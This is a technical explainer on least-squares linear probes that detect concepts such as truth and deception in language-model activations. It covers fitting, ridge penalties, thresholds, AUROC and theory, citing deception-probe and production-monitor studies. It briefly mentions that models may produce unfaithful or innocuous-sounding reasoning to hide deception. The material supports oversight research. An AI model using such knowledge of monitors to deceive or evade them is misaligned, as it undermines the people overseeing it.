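# Least-squares linear probes for detecting concepts in model activations

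## What a least-squares probe is and how it is fitted

A least-squares probe is a small statistical model that uses a neural network's internal state to estimate whether a concept applies to the text the network is processing. The concept might be "this statement is true" or "this answer is deceptive". The probe consists of a list of weights and one constant. A researcher fits them by linear regression on labeled examples, then uses them to score new texts. Fitting a probe does not change the network.

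### Activations and directions

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for every token. The vector's length is the model's width, which is 4,096 in Llama-2-7B, an open-weight model from Meta with 7 billion parameters, and 8,192 in the 70-billion-parameter version. Most probes use activations from the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output.

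A concept is readable from a direction if a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation tracks it. The weights define the direction in a space of 4,096 dimensions, and the sum measures how far along it an activation lies. For the concept of truth, activations of true statements should lie further along than those of false ones. The linear representation hypothesis is the conjecture that networks represent features in this way. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) ran almost 40,000 place names through the Llama-2 models and fitted linear probes to latitude and longitude. On held-out places, the probe for the 70-billion-parameter model explained 91% of the variance in location, only slightly less than the 93% explained by a small nonlinear network.

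A probe can read a concept from a direction that the model doesn't use, as Gurnee and Tegmark warn. The probe may also learn some of the information from its training labels rather than from the activations. If a model encoded only the country of each place, a latitude probe could still do fairly well, because the regression could assign each country its own latitude. When Gurnee and Tegmark held out whole countries, the average error of the probe on the 70-billion-parameter model rose from 0.071 to 0.164, on a scale where guessing gives 0.5. The probe still located places in unseen countries far better than chance, but it had learned some of the geography from the labels.

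A probe has thousands of weights, so it may also memorise its training labels. To check for this, Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, fitted the same ridge-penalised least-squares probe twice, once to real labels and once to random ones. In the early layers, probes for the base form of an English word reached an accuracy of 0.8 to 1.0, but probes fitted to random labels did about as well. For grammatical inflection (plural, past tense), accuracy was 0.4 to 0.6 higher with real labels than with random ones, so only the inflection result is good evidence of information in the activations.

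### Why read activations at all

Deception is hard to detect by reading a model's answer, because a competent deception looks like an honest reply. Some models write out a chain of thought before they answer, but in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) point to evidence that this text does not always reflect the reasoning behind the answer. They also expect that models may learn to produce innocuous-sounding text. Activations, which the model does not compose for a reader, are a second source of evidence.

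The other reason to use a probe is its low cost. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) note in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that checking every exchange with a second, comparably capable language model could double the running cost. The monitored model has already computed its activations, so a probe adds only its own arithmetic. Their team at Google DeepMind built probes to catch requests for help with cyberattacks, and the best ones matched prompted Gemini classifiers at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Those probes were more elaborate than a linear probe, which would be even cheaper but less accurate on long inputs. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) also reports that probes performed as well as or better than small language-model monitors, with orders of magnitude less computation.

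### From labelled texts to a table of numbers

Fitting starts with labeled texts. Labels for deception are hard to get, so many researchers create them artificially. Natarajan and colleagues presented the same factual statement as the model's own words twice, once after instructing the model to pretend to be honest and once after instructing it to pretend to be deceptive. They labeled each copy by the instruction the model received. They dropped the last five tokens of each statement so that the probe could not simply detect whether the statement was true.

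The researcher then runs the model on every text and saves the activations. The regression needs one vector per text, but a text has many tokens and a model has many layers, so the researcher must choose a layer and decide which tokens to use. Gurnee and Tegmark used the last token of each place name. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) used the last token of the whole prompt, because by then the model has processed everything before it. Others average over tokens. A linear probe gives the same result whether one averages the activations and then scores them or scores each token and then averages the scores.

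In Gurnee and Tegmark's experiments, probes for places and dates improved through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. For news headlines, probes did notably better on a full stop added after the headline than on its last word. Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 logistic probes for deception on Gemma 2 9B, a Google model. The choice of layer explained 2.7% of the variance in the probes' performance, the choice of tokens 0.6%, and the wording of the honest and deceptive instructions 70.6%. The study compared only layers 20, 25 and 31, so the 2.7% does not measure the effect of choosing an early layer.

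The result is a table with one row per text and one column per dimension. The next step is to centre the activations by subtracting each column's average over the training texts. The last step before fitting is to turn the labels into numbers, usually +1 for texts with the concept and −1 for texts without it. According to the reference page *sklearn.linear_model.RidgeClassifier*, this classifier from the widely used Python library scikit-learn applies the same coding and then treats the task as regression. Coding the labels as 0 and 1 instead would halve the weights without changing their direction.

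### Solving for the weights

Write $a_i$ for the activation of text $i$, $y_i$ for its label, $w$ for the weight vector and $b$ for the intercept. The score of a text is $w^\top a_i + b$, and the least-squares probe minimises the total squared gap between scores and labels over the $n$ training texts:

$$L(w,b)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(w^\top a_i+b-y_i\right)^2$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $b$ to zero gives $b=\bar y-w^\top\bar a$, where the bars denote training averages. That is why centring works. As Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, observe, fitting an intercept is equivalent to centring activations and labels and fitting without one. Let $X$ be the table of centred activations and $y$ the column of centred labels. Setting the derivative with respect to $w$ to zero then gives the normal equations, and solving them gives the weights:

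$$X^\top X\,w=X^\top y,\qquad w=(X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top y$$

A toy case shows the formula at work. Suppose a model of width two gives two true statements the activations (13, 6) and (11, 4), and two false ones (9, 6) and (7, 4). The average is (10, 5), so the centred activations are (3, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−3, −1). Here

$$X^\top X=\begin{pmatrix}20&4\\4&4\end{pmatrix},\qquad X^\top y=\begin{pmatrix}8\\0\end{pmatrix},\qquad w=\begin{pmatrix}0.5\\-0.5\end{pmatrix}$$

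and $b=0-(5-2.5)=-2.5$. The first statement scores 6.5 − 3 − 2.5 = 1, and the other three also land exactly on their labels. The second coordinate has the same average in both classes, so on its own it is useless for telling true from false. The fit gives it weight anyway, because subtracting it cancels variation in the first coordinate that has nothing to do with truth.

The inverse exists only if the activations vary in every dimension, which takes more texts than dimensions. Emneby and colleagues used 8,000 prompts for a width of 4,096 for this reason. Many probing datasets are far smaller. The usual remedy is a ridge penalty, an added cost on the squared length of the weight vector:

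$$L_{\text{ridge}}=L+\lambda\lVert w\rVert^2,\qquad w=(X^\top X+\lambda I)^{-1}X^\top y$$

The matrix $I$ has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The penalty doesn't include the intercept, so the formula for $b$ stays the same. For any $\lambda$ above zero, there is exactly one solution, regardless of the number of texts. With $\lambda=4$, the toy weights become roughly (0.36, −0.18). This vector is shorter than before and tilted towards the first coordinate, because the penalty shrinks the weights most along the directions in which activations vary least.

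Researchers usually pick $\lambda$ by cross-validation, which means fitting the probe on part of the training data, measuring its error on the rest, and repeating this for a range of $\lambda$ values. Ridge regression has an efficient shortcut for leaving out one example at a time, which Gurnee and Tegmark used. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) applied it to ridge probes with an intercept, trying 29 values from 0.01 to 100,000 for transformer activations. The chosen $\lambda$ is meaningful mainly for its own dataset, because $X^\top X$ grows with the number of examples and with the square of the activations' size. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) selected a $\lambda$ of about 15 million for a ridge fit to 500 vectors of width 5,376.

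### What the fit costs at width 4,096

The finished probe consists of 4,096 weights, an intercept and a threshold, which occupy about 16 kilobytes at four bytes per number. Scoring one activation takes 4,096 multiplications and as many additions.

Fitting a probe takes more memory and computation than applying one. The matrix $X^\top X$ has 4,096 × 4,096 entries, about 16.8 million, which take up 67 megabytes at four bytes each and twice that in double precision. When there are at least as many examples as dimensions, scikit-learn's *Linear Models* gives the computation for a least-squares fit as on the order of the number of examples times the width squared. For 8,000 texts, that is about 134 billion multiplications, which a current desktop computer can do in seconds. A program can add each text's contribution to $X^\top X$, $X^\top y$ and the averages as it goes, then discard that text's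 activation vector. Because $X^\top X$ doesn't depend on the labels, a probe for a second concept on the same texts can reuse it, which avoids most of the computation.

### Thresholds, recall and AUROC

A threshold turns the probe's score into a decision. Zero, halfway between the two codes, is the natural default, but it treats false alarms and missed cases as equally bad. It is better to choose the threshold on held-out texts that were not used to fit the weights. Kramár and colleagues chose theirs by minimising a weighted sum of the two error rates, with the heaviest weight on false alarms over harmless traffic. They drew the validation texts from a different distribution than the test texts, so that the threshold would not be tuned to the test distribution.

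Three measures describe the probe's performance. Recall is the share of positive examples that the probe flags. The false positive rate is the share of negative examples that it flags. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, needs no threshold. It is the probability that a random positive example scores above a random negative one, with ties counted as half.

Suppose three deceptive answers score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, and four honest ones score 0.7, 0.1, −0.3 and −0.8. A threshold of 0.5 flags two of the three deceptive answers and one of the four honest ones, for a recall of 67% and a false positive rate of 25%. Raising the threshold to 0.8 removes the false positive but cuts recall to 33%. The deceptive answer scores higher in ten of the twelve possible pairs of a deceptive and an honest answer, so AUROC is 10/12, or 0.83, at either threshold. A probe with a good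 AUROC can therefore still classify answers poorly if its threshold is badly chosen.

### Other ways to choose the weights

Least squares is one fitting rule among several that produce the same kind of object, a weight vector and an intercept.

The weight vector of a difference-in-means probe, or mass-mean probe, is the average activation of the positive class minus that of the negative class. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) uses this probe to detect deception by applying a threshold to its score. The probe does not account for how activations scatter around the two averages, so in the toy case it would put all its weight on the first coordinate.

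A logistic probe converts the score $s$ into a probability, $1/(1+e^{-s})$, and is fitted by finding the weights that make the recorded labels most probable. Confident correct scores add very little to its loss. A positive example with a score of 10 has a logistic loss below 0.0001, but a squared error of 81, because the score exceeds its target of 1 by 9. Logistic fitting has no closed-form solution, so a program approximates the weights iteratively.

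A maximum-margin probe, or linear support vector machine, places the boundary so that the gap to the nearest examples on either side is as wide as possible. If no boundary separates the classes, the fit adds a penalty for each example that falls short of the margin, in proportion to the shortfall. Examples well beyond the margin have no effect on the result.

According to the scikit-learn guide, classifiers fitted with a squared-error loss can in practice reach cross-validation scores similar to those of classifiers fitted with other losses, even though squared error might seem a questionable choice for classification. The guide includes no experiment to support this claim.

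### Origins

In 1936, Ronald Fisher published his linear discriminant, the weighted sum of measurements that best separates two groups relative to the spread within each. For two classes, the unpenalised least-squares weights point in the same direction. Arthur Hoerl and Robert Kennard introduced ridge regression in 1970 to stabilise least squares when the data hardly vary in some directions. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced the word "probe" and compared the classifiers to thermometers placed at many points in a network. In ResNet-50, an image classifier, the probes' error fell from 99% at the input to 31% at the last block. Alain and Bengio fitted them by cross-entropy, the multi-class form of the logistic rule. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) used ridge regression to fit their probes for place and time.

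Many current deception probes are logistic. Natarajan and colleagues use logistic probes, as does *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026), which chooses the penalty by cross-validated AUROC. *Beyond Liars' Bench* has a logistic baseline alongside its difference-in-means probe, and *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) uses the same two types of probe. A finding about a logistic probe applies to a least-squares probe only if there is reason to think the two would rank the same texts in much the same order.

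## Theory: why a fit that misclassifies training examples can still give a good direction

Suppose a model of width one gives two negative examples the activations 0 and 1, and two positive examples the activations 2 and 21. With labels of −1 and +1, the least-squares probe has a weight of 22/302, or about 0.073, and an intercept of −0.437. The four scores are −0.44, −0.36, −0.29 and 1.09. The score crosses zero at an activation of 6, so a threshold of zero misclassifies the positive example at 2. But both positive examples score higher than both negative ones, so the AUROC is 1. A threshold of −0.33, which corresponds to an activation of 1.5, classifies all four examples correctly.

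### Scores that are "too correct"

The example at 21 causes the misclassification, even though it lies far on the correct side. If its activation were 3, the weight would be 0.8, the scores would be −1.2, −0.4, 0.4 and 1.2, and a threshold of zero would separate the classes. That same probe would give an activation of 21 a score of 15.6. Because the target is 1, this example would add about 213 to the total squared error, while the other three together would add less than 1. A much flatter line that crosses zero further to the right avoids most of that error. The least-squares line misclassifies one example, but its total squared error is 2.40, compared with 2.74 for the best line that crosses zero at 1.5, which would separate the classes.

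Liang and Recht (2021), in *Interpolating Classifiers Make Few Mistakes*, write that squared loss appears to penalise models for being "too correct". They add that the label numbers are arbitrary, so the size of the minimum squared error reveals little about the classification problem. They still defend the method because it works very well in practice, citing experiments by Shankar and colleagues in which more sophisticated classifiers had no advantage on popular data sets.

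In a logistic probe, by contrast, the example at 21 would have almost no influence on the boundary, because the loss is close to zero for confident correct scores. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), a study of how language models represent true and false statements, points out that logistic regression on separable data converges to the maximum-margin boundary. For these four examples, that boundary is at 1.5.

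When activations have only one dimension, a probe can only rank examples by their activation or in the reverse order. The far example therefore moves the point where the probe's output crosses zero but doesn't change the ranking. In thousands of dimensions, it can also change the direction of the weight vector, which the later section on outliers and wrong labels covers. To judge the direction of a probe with many weights, we need to know what least squares optimises, since it does not minimise the number of errors.

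### Least squares gives the Fisher direction

Let $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ be the average activations of the positive and negative classes, and let $\delta=\mu_+-\mu_-$ be the difference in means. The within-class scatter $S$ measures how far examples lie from their own class average:

$$S=\sum_{i\in +}(a_i-\mu_+)(a_i-\mu_+)^\top+\sum_{i\in -}(a_i-\mu_-)(a_i-\mu_-)^\top$$

Dividing $S$ by the number of examples gives the within-class covariance. Fisher's linear discriminant, in the form that *Sparse quadratic classification rules via linear dimension reduction* (2017) uses, is the direction $v$ that maximises

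$$J(v)=\frac{(v^\top\delta)^2}{v^\top S\,v}$$

The ratio is largest when $v$ is $S^{-1}\delta$ or any nonzero multiple of it. Substituting $u=S^{1/2}v$ turns the ratio into the squared length of $S^{-1/2}\delta$ times the squared cosine of the angle between $S^{-1/2}\delta$ and $u$, so the best $u$ is parallel to $S^{-1/2}\delta$. This substitution is a form of whitening, a change of coordinates that makes the within-class spread equal in all directions. In whitened coordinates, the best direction is the difference in means, and converting it back to the original coordinates gives $S^{-1}\delta$.

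The weights of a least-squares probe point in the same direction. Treder (2018), in *Cross-validation in high-dimensional spaces*, gives a derivation that works for any two label codes and any class sizes. Let the codes be $z_+$ and $z_-$, let the classes have $n_+$ and $n_-$ examples out of $n$, and write $c=n_+n_-/n$. Both sides of the normal equations then split up neatly:

$$X^\top X=S+c\,\delta\delta^\top,\qquad X^\top y=c\,(z_+-z_-)\,\delta$$

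The first identity divides the total scatter of the activations into scatter within the classes and scatter between their averages. The second holds because the labels take only two values. Putting both into $X^\top X\,w=X^\top y$ and moving one term to the right gives

$$S\,w=c\left(z_+-z_--\delta^\top w\right)\delta$$

Everything in front of the last $\delta$ is a single number, so $w$ must be a multiple of $S^{-1}\delta$. Solving for that number gives

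$$w=\frac{c\,(z_+-z_-)}{1+c\,\delta^\top S^{-1}\delta}\;S^{-1}\delta$$

The multiple is positive whenever the positive class has the larger code, so the probe also points in the right direction. In the four-example case, $\delta=11$, $S=181$ and $c=1$, so the formula gives the weight of 0.073.

A least-squares fit maximises Fisher's ratio on the training data no matter how many training examples it misclassifies with a threshold at zero. The derivation does not assume that the classes are normally distributed, but it does require $S$ to be invertible, so it does not cover fits with fewer examples than dimensions. Such a probe can match its labels exactly, and the next section covers that case.

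The label codes affect only the length of $w$. Class proportions can also change its direction, because $S$ adds up the scatter of both classes and the larger class contributes more. Treder's statement that they do not change the direction holds as long as $S$ keeps its shape. Suppose the class averages differ by (2, 0) and both coordinates have unit variance in each class, with a correlation of 0.8 among positives and 0 among negatives. The Fisher direction is then (1, −0.08) with 10% positives, (1, −0.4) with balanced classes, and (1, −0.72) with 90% positives. Least squares gives the Fisher direction in all three cases.

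### The threshold depends on class balance

The intercept is $b=\bar y-w^\top\bar a$, and both averages depend on how many examples each class has. With codes of ±1, the score at the midpoint between the two class averages is

$$\frac{(n_+-n_-)/n}{1+c\,\delta^\top S^{-1}\delta}$$

The score at the midpoint between the class means is zero only if the classes are the same size. When positives are rare, that score is negative, so an example must lie well past the midpoint, toward the positive mean, to score above zero.

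The effect can be large. Suppose two classes are normally distributed along a line, with unit variance and means 2 apart, and only 10% of the examples are positive. For a large sample, the least-squares probe gives the average positive example a score of −0.32 and the average negative example −0.85. A threshold of zero flags 11% of the positives and fewer than 0.1% of the negatives. A threshold of −0.59, midway between the two average scores, flags 84% of the positives and 16% of the negatives. The AUROC, which does not depend on the threshold, is 0.92. A researcher who looked only at recall with a threshold of zero would wrongly conclude that the probe had failed to find the concept.

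With nine negatives for every positive, the midpoint produces more false alarms than correct detections, so it is not always the better threshold. Treder suggests training on equal numbers from each class or adjusting the intercept afterwards, but notes that neither is necessary if performance is measured by AUROC.

The threshold can be poor even when the classes are the same size. In the balanced four-example case, the score crosses zero at 6, the midpoint between the class averages of 0.5 and 11.5. This is a poor threshold because one positive example lies so far from the other.

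### The reverse regression gives the difference in means

The least-squares probe predicts labels from activations. One can also run the regression in the other direction and predict activations from labels. The model is then $a_i\approx u+v\,y_i$, where $u$ and $v$ are vectors, and the fit minimises the total squared distance between the two sides. Each coordinate of the activation has its own simple regression on the label, and together the slopes are

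$$v=\frac{X^\top y}{y^\top y}=\frac{c\,(z_+-z_-)\,\delta}{c\,(z_+-z_-)^2}=\frac{\delta}{z_+-z_-}$$

With labels of ±1, $v$ is half the difference in means. A difference-in-means probe therefore also comes from a least-squares fit, one that predicts the activation from the label. The formula contains no inverse matrix, so the spread within the classes does not affect the direction. In the previous section's toy case, the reverse regression gives (2, 0), whereas the least-squares weights were (0.5, −0.5).

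The reverse regression gives the direction in which the average activation changes with the label. The forward regression finds the weighted sum of coordinates that best predicts the label, so it also uses coordinates that only help to cancel noise.

*The Geometry of Truth* describes a scenario in which this difference matters. A model represents truth along a direction $\theta_t$ and some other feature along $\theta_f$, and the two directions are not at right angles. The other feature varies from statement to statement, independently of truth. One way to write this is

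$$a=y\,\theta_t+f\,\theta_f+\varepsilon$$

where $y$ is the label (±1), $f$ is the strength of the other feature, with mean zero and variance $s^2$, and $\varepsilon$ is noise with variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction. The difference in means is $2\theta_t$, so the reverse regression recovers the truth direction. The Fisher direction is proportional to

$$\theta_t-\frac{s^2\,\theta_f^\top\theta_t}{\sigma^2+s^2\lVert\theta_f\rVert^2}\;\theta_f$$

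The second term removes part of the overlap with $\theta_f$. The more the other feature varies, the closer the probe is to perpendicular to $\theta_f$. If $\theta_t$ and $\theta_f$ are already perpendicular, the correction is zero and both regressions give $\theta_t$. The paper's argument is about logistic regression, but the formula implies the same tilt with least squares.

So a least-squares weight vector can detect truth very well without being the direction along which the model represents it. The reverse regression recovers $\theta_t$ only if the other feature is unrelated to truth in the training texts. For example, if the true statements are longer on average and $\theta_f$ is the direction for length, the difference in means includes a multiple of $\theta_f$.

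Whitening the activations before fitting makes the least-squares direction match the difference in means. Luthra, Bryant and colleagues (2026) prove in *Which Tasks Survive Self-Supervised Learning?* that with centred, whitened activations and balanced labels of ±1, the least-squares weights for the whole population are exactly half the difference in means. The squared length of the weight vector then equals the share of the label variance that the probe explains.

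### For Gaussian classes, the best possible probe still makes errors

Fisher's ratio takes account only of averages and spreads, so in general some other direction might rank examples better. There is one standard model in which no other direction can. Suppose both classes have Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions with different averages and the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$. The best evidence for the positive class is then the likelihood ratio, which is how probable an activation is among positives divided by how probable it is among negatives. As the tutorial *Linear and Quadratic Discriminant Analysis* (2019) shows, the quadratic terms of the two densities cancel when the covariances are equal. What remains is linear in the activation:

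$$\log\frac{p_+(a)}{p_-(a)}=\delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}\left(a-\frac{\mu_++\mu_-}{2}\right)$$

The weights are $\Sigma^{-1}\delta$, the Fisher direction. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, ranking examples by their likelihood ratio gives the highest possible recall at every false positive rate, so no other score, including one from a nonlinear network, can have a higher AUROC. With enough training data, $S$ becomes proportional to $\Sigma$, and the least-squares probe converges to this optimum.

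The AUROC follows from the distribution of the scores. For any direction $w$, subtract the score of a random negative example from that of a random positive one. The result is Gaussian with mean $w^\top\delta$ and variance $2\,w^\top\Sigma w$, and the AUROC is the probability that it exceeds zero. With $\Phi$ for the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian,

$$\text{AUROC}(w)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{w^\top\delta}{\sqrt{2\,w^\top\Sigma w}}\right)$$

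For the Fisher direction this simplifies to

$$\text{AUROC}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{D}{\sqrt2}\right),\qquad D=\sqrt{\delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}\delta}$$

The Mahalanobis distance $D$ between the classes is the gap between their average scores along the best direction, measured in standard deviations of the score. With balanced classes, the best threshold is the midpoint between those averages, and the error rate there is $\Phi(-D/2)$.

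| Mahalanobis distance $D$ | Highest possible AUROC | Lowest possible error rate, balanced classes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.76 | 31% |
| 2 | 0.92 | 16% |
| 3 | 0.98 | 7% |
| 4 | 0.998 | 2% |

At $D=2$, the best possible probe has an AUROC of 0.92 and still misclassifies 16% of the examples, because the classes overlap. A probe that classified every example in a large training set correctly would have fit noise in the sample, and would classify no more than 84% of new texts correctly.

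Logistic regression gives the same direction as least squares in this model. *The Geometry of Truth* proves that, with unlimited data from two Gaussian classes with a shared covariance, the logistic direction is proportional to $\Sigma^{-1}\delta$. This is a good reason to apply findings about logistic probes to least-squares probes, but it is weaker when data are scarce, when the classes have different covariances, or when a few activations lie far from the rest.

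### A direction that is best on one dataset can be poor on another

The Fisher direction is the best one for the covariance in the training data. A two-dimensional case shows how much it can gain from that covariance, and how much it can lose if the covariance changes. Let the class averages differ by (2, 0), and let both coordinates have unit variance and a correlation of 0.8 within each class. Then

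$$\Sigma=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.8\\0.8&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad \Sigma^{-1}\delta\;\propto\;\begin{pmatrix}1\\-0.8\end{pmatrix}$$

A difference-in-means probe uses only the first coordinate. Its scores have a standard deviation of 1 within each class and a gap of 2 between the class averages, so the AUROC is $\Phi(2/\sqrt2)=0.921$. The least-squares probe subtracts 0.8 times the second coordinate from the first. The gap is still 2 because the second coordinate has the same average in both classes, but the subtraction cancels much of the noise, so the standard deviation drops to 0.6. The AUROC rises to 0.991, and the error rate at the midpoint falls from 16% to 5%.

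Now suppose that in new texts the correlation is −0.8, with the averages and variances unchanged. Subtracting the second coordinate then adds noise, which raises the standard deviation of the least-squares scores to 1.71 and lowers their AUROC to 0.796. The difference-in-means probe still has an AUROC of 0.921, because the correlation has no effect on its scores. The classes are as separable as before, and a probe with weights (1, 0.8) would reach 0.991 on the new texts, but the old least-squares probe has the wrong sign on its second weight.

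The least-squares probe loses its advantage before the correlation reverses. The two probes do equally well at a correlation of 0.4, and below that the difference in means is better. At a correlation of zero, the least-squares probe's AUROC is 0.865. Least squares is therefore the better choice if the relationships between coordinates stay roughly as they were in training, but a researcher who expects new kinds of text has reason to consider the difference in means.

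*The Geometry of Truth* applies this logic in its own tests. It multiplies the difference in means by the inverse covariance for held-out statements from the probe's training dataset, and leaves the difference in means uncorrected for other datasets. That choice rests on the theoretical argument, while the experiments that compare fitting rules test how LDA probes actually transfer to new datasets.

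### Labels that follow a curve rather than a line

Concept labels are rarely a linear function of the activation. As a statement's activation moves along a direction, the label for whether it is true jumps from −1 to +1 at some point, and a straight line describes a jump badly. Linear regression can still find the right direction under certain conditions, as David Brillinger showed in papers from 1977 and 1982. *Regression Analysis Under Link Violation* (Li and Duan, 1989) extended the result from least squares to a large family of fitting rules.

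The result concerns labels that depend on the activation only through one projection, $t=\beta^\top a$. The dependence may be a step, an S-curve or something less regular, and it may include chance. If the conditions hold, the least-squares weights converge to a multiple of $\beta$ as the number of examples grows. There are three conditions:

- The label depends on the activation only through $t$. Once $t$ is known, the rest of the activation carries no further information about the label.
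- The average activation at a given value of $t$ is a linear function of $t$. This holds for every elliptical distribution, meaning one whose contours of equal density are ellipses around a common centre. Gaussian distributions are elliptical.
- The label and $t$ have a nonzero correlation.

The proof is short. Let the activations be centred, with covariance $C$ over both classes together. The second condition implies that the average activation at a given $t$ is $C\beta\,t/(\beta^\top C\beta)$. By the first condition, the label is related to the activation only through $t$, so

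$$\operatorname{cov}(a,y)=\frac{C\beta}{\beta^\top C\beta}\,\operatorname{cov}(t,y)$$

The least-squares weights for the whole population are $C^{-1}\operatorname{cov}(a,y)$, and the two covariance matrices cancel:

$$w=\frac{\operatorname{cov}(t,y)}{\operatorname{var}(t)}\,\beta$$

The shape of the curve affects only the number in front of $\beta$. *Merging Two Cultures* (2021) uses Stein's lemma, an identity for covariances of Gaussian variables, to derive the same proportionality for Gaussian inputs.

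Let $t$ be Gaussian with mean zero and unit variance, and let an example be positive exactly when $t$ exceeds 1, which makes about 16% of examples positive. The least-squares score is $0.484\,t-0.683$. This straight line fits the step function of the labels badly, but its direction is exactly right and its AUROC is 1, so all the classification errors come from the threshold. The score crosses zero at $t=1.41$, so a threshold of zero misses every positive example between 1 and 1.41, which is about half of all positives.

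The third condition is easy to meet. According to *Least squares estimation in the monotone single index model* (2016), it holds automatically if the average label never falls as $t$ rises and is not constant. Most concept probes already rely on this assumption, since a higher score is supposed to mean that the concept is more likely to apply. *Linear regression estimation in non-linear single index models* (2016) states that, in the Gaussian case, one can recover the direction however far the curve deviates from a line, provided the correlation is not zero. One of its simulations draws responses from a logistic curve, the curve that a logistic probe uses.

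Li and Duan's version covers any rule that minimises a convex loss, meaning one that curves upwards or is straight, as long as the expected loss has a proper minimum. Squared and logistic loss are both convex, so under the conditions above, least-squares and logistic probes converge to the same direction even when neither describes the labels correctly. Logistic loss has no minimum if the classes are separable and there is no penalty, because lengthening weights that separate the classes always reduces the loss.

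The second condition is the hardest to justify for real activations. Two Gaussian classes with a shared covariance satisfy it along the Fisher direction, even if their mixture has two peaks. But activations for texts from a few topics or templates may form clusters that violate it.

For example, let the first coordinate be 0, 1 or 2 with equal probability, and let the label be −1 at 0 and +1 at 1 and 2. The second coordinate averages 1, 0 and 1 at those three values, with independent noise of variance 2/9. The first coordinate alone determines the label, so the right direction is (1, 0). Least squares gives (1, −0.5), about 27 degrees off, because the second coordinate's average is a curved function of the first, and subtracting half of the second coordinate fits the step in the label better than a straight line in the first coordinate alone.

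Duan and Li (1991), in *A Bias Bound for Least Squares Linear Regression*, show that this kind of error has a limit, which depends on how curved the relationship between the activations and $t$ is and on $R^2$, the share of the label variance that the regression explains. If the curvature is small compared with $R^2$, the direction is nearly right. The bound is tight, because Duan and Li construct cases that reach it. A poor fit to the labels therefore suggests a bad direction only when the relationship is also curved. For example, the best probe for balanced Gaussian classes at $D=2$ has an $R^2$ of 0.5, but its direction is optimal.

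### When the class averages coincide

If the two classes have the same average activation, $\delta$ and the least-squares weights are zero, so every example gets the same score. Switching to any other convex loss, including the logistic loss, does not help, because the best linear predictor is still a constant, according to a theorem by Belrose and colleagues cited in *The Geometry of Truth*.

An exclusive-or pattern has this property. One example uses statements of the form "The city of X is in Y" and their negations. The first coordinate is +1 if the city and country match and −1 if they don't. The second is +1 for a plain statement and −1 for one that contains "not". True statements then lie at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), false ones at (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and both classes have mean (0, 0). Any weight vector gives the true statements two opposite scores, $s$ and $-s$, and the false statements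 another such pair, so the AUROC is always 0.5. The product of the two coordinates would separate the classes perfectly. The labels depend on two projections instead of one, which violates the first of Brillinger's conditions.

A similar pattern occurs in Llama-2-13B. *The Geometry of Truth* compares the model's activations on two datasets, one of plain statements about cities and one of their negations. In the early layers, true and false statements separate along the same axis in both datasets, but in opposite directions. These directions rotate in later layers and eventually align. One interpretation in the paper is that early layers represent a feature such as "close association" between city and country, while later layers represent a more abstract concept that tracks truth in both datasets. If so, a least-squares probe trained on both datasets would find little in the early layers,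 even though a probe trained on either one alone could work well.

Classes can also have the same mean but different spreads. Suppose activations along some direction have a mean of zero for both deceptive and honest answers, but a standard deviation of 3 for deceptive answers and 1 for honest ones. Very high and very low values then both suggest deception. The label depends on a single projection but has zero correlation with it, so the third condition fails. A linear score along the direction has an AUROC of 0.5, while the square of the activation has an AUROC of 0.80. In a finite sample, the two means differ slightly by chance, so the regression still returns nonzero weights, and only testing on held-out examples shows that they are useless.

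## Theory: more dimensions than examples, and what the ridge penalty does

Many probing datasets contain a few hundred texts, while each activation has thousands of dimensions. With 400 texts and a width of 4,096, a least-squares probe has 4,097 free parameters (the weights and the intercept) but only 400 equations, one per text. If the activations are linearly independent, meaning that no activation is a weighted sum of the others, the probe can fit any labelling exactly. It would score every training text at exactly its label, +1 or −1, even if the labels were assigned at random.

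A probe can perfectly separate a training set with fewer examples than dimensions even if the model doesn't represent the concept, so evidence that it does has to come from held-out texts.

### How many labellings a linear probe can separate

Thomas Cover published a general count in 1965. Suppose $n$ activations of dimension $d$ are in general position, so that no $d+1$ of them lie on a common hyperplane. Of the $2^n$ ways to label them, a linear probe with a threshold can separate

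$$C(n,d)=2\sum_{k=0}^{d}\binom{n-1}{k}$$

For the four corners of a square, the count is 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 out of 16 labellings. The two exceptions are the exclusive-or labellings from the previous section. When $n$ is at most $d+1$, the formula gives $2^n$, the total number of labellings.

A probe can still separate most labellings well beyond that point. Cover's theorem implies that separation is very likely once the dimension exceeds half the number of examples, as Ardeshir, Sanford and Hsu (2021) note in *Support vector machines and linear regression coincide with very high-dimensional features*. At a width of 4,096, a probe can separate about 98% of all labellings of 8,000 texts, half of those of 8,194 texts, and about 1% of those of 8,400.

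Least squares minimizes squared error rather than searching for a separating direction, and with more than 4,097 texts it generally cannot match random labels exactly. On its training texts, the probe still explains an average of $d/(n-1)$ of the variance in random labels, which is 51% for 8,000 texts.

### The minimum-norm solution

When an exact fit exists and there are more dimensions than texts, infinitely many weight vectors achieve it. Adding any vector perpendicular to all the centred activations leaves every training score unchanged. The usual convention is to take the shortest weight vector, the minimum-norm solution:

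$$w_{\min}=\arg\min_w \lVert w\rVert\quad\text{subject to}\quad Xw=y$$

Liang and Recht describe it as the limit of ridge regression as the penalty goes to zero. An identity for the ridge weights shows what this solution looks like:

$$(X^\top X+\lambda I)^{-1}X^\top y=X^\top(XX^\top+\lambda I)^{-1}y$$

The right-hand side is a weighted sum of the training activations, so the probe gives no weight to directions orthogonal to all of them. Computing it also requires inverting only a 400 × 400 matrix instead of a 4,096 × 4,096 one.

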